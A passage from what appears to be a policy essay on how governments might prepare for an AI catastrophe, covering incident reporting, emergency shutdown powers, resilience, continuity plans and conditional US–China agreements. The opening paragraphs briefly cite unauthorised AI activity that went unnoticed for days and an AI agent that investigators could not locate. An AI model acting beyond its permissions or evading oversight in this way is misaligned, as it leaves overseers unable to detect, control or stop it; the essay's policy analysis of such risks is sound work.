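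Reporting deadlines also save less time than they seem to, because a company can report only what it has noticed. In the British test of July 2026, unauthorised activity continued for three days before anyone noticed it, and Anthropic took until August to find a case from January. Cutting a deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have made little difference in either case. Better monitoring by developers and data-centre operators would have helped more.

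Reports still matter, because officials cannot respond to an incident they have not heard of, and years of reports would show them which warning signs to trust. California may go further, since Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law, and a state order would face the same practical obstacles as a federal one, such as an agent that investigators cannot locate, an example from Colgan and colleagues.

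### Would resilience soften the shock?

If only severe harm can persuade governments to pool control of AI, then measures that reduce harm also reduce the pressure on them. The earlier threshold model shows when this matters. Take 2,000 events with a forcing threshold of 10, a disabling threshold of 40 and an exponent of 1:

| Preparation | Events that persuade | Events that disable | Events that persuade without disabling |
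|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Halve all harm | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Double only the disabling threshold | 200 | 25 | 175 |

Halving all harm would halve governments' opportunities to build a joint body, but it would also halve the number of disasters that disable governments and save a great many lives. Few people would defend leaving hospitals without generators to keep voters frightened. Governments can also protect the capacities a joint body needs, such as hotlines, chip registers and inspectors' transport, without softening the shock, because these do not make the public feel safer during a disaster.

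Resilience could also weaken the pressure by making the AI race more attractive. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries which handle AI accidents well could overtake countries that got advanced AI first. For example, if one country gains 100 from AI and loses 50 to accidents, while a slower but better-prepared rival gains 80 and loses 15, the rival has the larger net gain, 65 compared with 50.

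This gives governments a selfish reason to prepare before a catastrophe, which could raise the disabling threshold. But if the first country then cut its losses to 15 as well, it would gain 85 from AI and have less reason to give up its programme. Mazarr would reply that a resilient country is less afraid of its rival, and that this fear is what makes the race so dangerous. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger. Protecting the public makes sense either way, but whether resilience can be expected to lead to pooling depends on which effect is larger.

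### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years. Within weeks, officials used it to put climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference. By the time it ended, parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law.

Leaders could be even more tempted to misuse powers over AI. More than a billion people use AI systems, so a leader who could switch them off might silence critics or ruin a company that supported the opposition. Frazier's complaint that nobody has settled when a shutdown would be justified applies here too, because a vague power is easier to abuse.

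Wilkinson and colleagues propose contingency powers that start only under conditions defined in advance. Governments could then demand data quickly, restrict AI systems temporarily and activate international channels, subject to courts, public scrutiny and strict transparency. This is reasonable for a democracy whose courts still work, and better than the likely alternative, in which frightened leaders improvise powers with no limits. In China, where courts answer to the Communist Party, the same safeguards would constrain the government much less.

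A time limit on emergency powers would help, but it would create a difficulty for the joint body. If the powers lapsed after 60 days unless the legislature renewed them, there would be enough time to stop training runs but not to build a permanent inspection system. The legislature would therefore have to be able to meet and pass ordinary laws before the powers ran out, which makes continuity plans for parliaments as important as those for presidents.

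### Plans that nobody has tried

During the Cold War, the American government built a secret bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. It was about four hours' drive from Washington, which a Soviet missile could reach in roughly 30 minutes. Staff kept the bunker ready for three decades, until a newspaper revealed it in 1992. The sociologist Lee Clarke called plans of this kind "fantasy documents", because they reassure people that an organisation can control something it has never managed.

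Officials first put American continuity plans into effect on 11 September 2001. President Bush's line from Air Force One to the vice president in the White House shelter kept cutting out, even though the country's networks were mostly intact. The plans kept lawful leaders in charge, but a long blackout would test them far more severely.

Governments can practise their response to an AI catastrophe in advance. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, and Smith and colleagues list such a plan among their three priorities, along with stronger infrastructure and the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks rapidly. Exercises can reveal faults before a real emergency, but governments then have to fix them. In 2016, a British exercise called Cygnus showed that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. Much of the recommended work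 was still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

Governments cannot rehearse a whole plan, since none will switch off a country's power for a month as a test. They can test parts of it, for instance by running a ministry for a weekend without its main network or restoring a chip register from a copy held abroad. These tests would not prove that the parts work together. Plans also need more than one way to do each essential job, in case one fails. An untested plan is still usually better than none, unless leaders take more risks because they trust it.

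### Would well-prepared states still need a catastrophe?

Governments can do much of this preparation alone. The United States can harden its grid and Britain can expand its institute without trusting any other country. Draft treaties, shared triggers and joint exercises need both the United States and China, and arranging them takes nearly as much cooperation as they are meant to prepare for. A ready-made treaty, for example, requires the two governments to agree on their main duties and on how to check compliance. If they could do that, they might sign the treaty right away instead of holding it in reserve.

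A conditional promise is easier to make, however. Suppose a government would lose 40 units of value by giving up its national AI programme, and the agreed trigger has a 5% chance of occurring each year. Promising to give up the programme if the trigger occurs carries an expected loss of only 2 units in the first year. The government might accept that while refusing to give up the programme now. But once the trigger occurs, the loss is 40 units again, and the government may break its promise. The promise would be most useful if the disaster had also made leaders value a separate programme less.

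The Kigali Amendment is also evidence that governments don't need a catastrophe to act, because they adopted a draft they had already prepared without waiting for one. As with CFCs, though, they had substitutes to switch to.

Smaller dangers might also add up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a game and finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could make it worthwhile for rivals to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI. Mazarr likewise expects a long series of separate threats. The events of 2026 partly fit this view, since incidents that killed nobody helped bring about talks, company commitments and the proposed Compact.

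States that had agreed on triggers, practised together and exchanged chip records would probably accept a verified halt after a much smaller shock, or perhaps without one. Sharing a single AI programme is a bigger step, and neither the drafts nor the laws of 2026 come close to providing for it. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "second-best" to agreeing beforehand. For the United States and China, the two may differ fairly little, because they would have to negotiate with each other the preparations that would save the most time.
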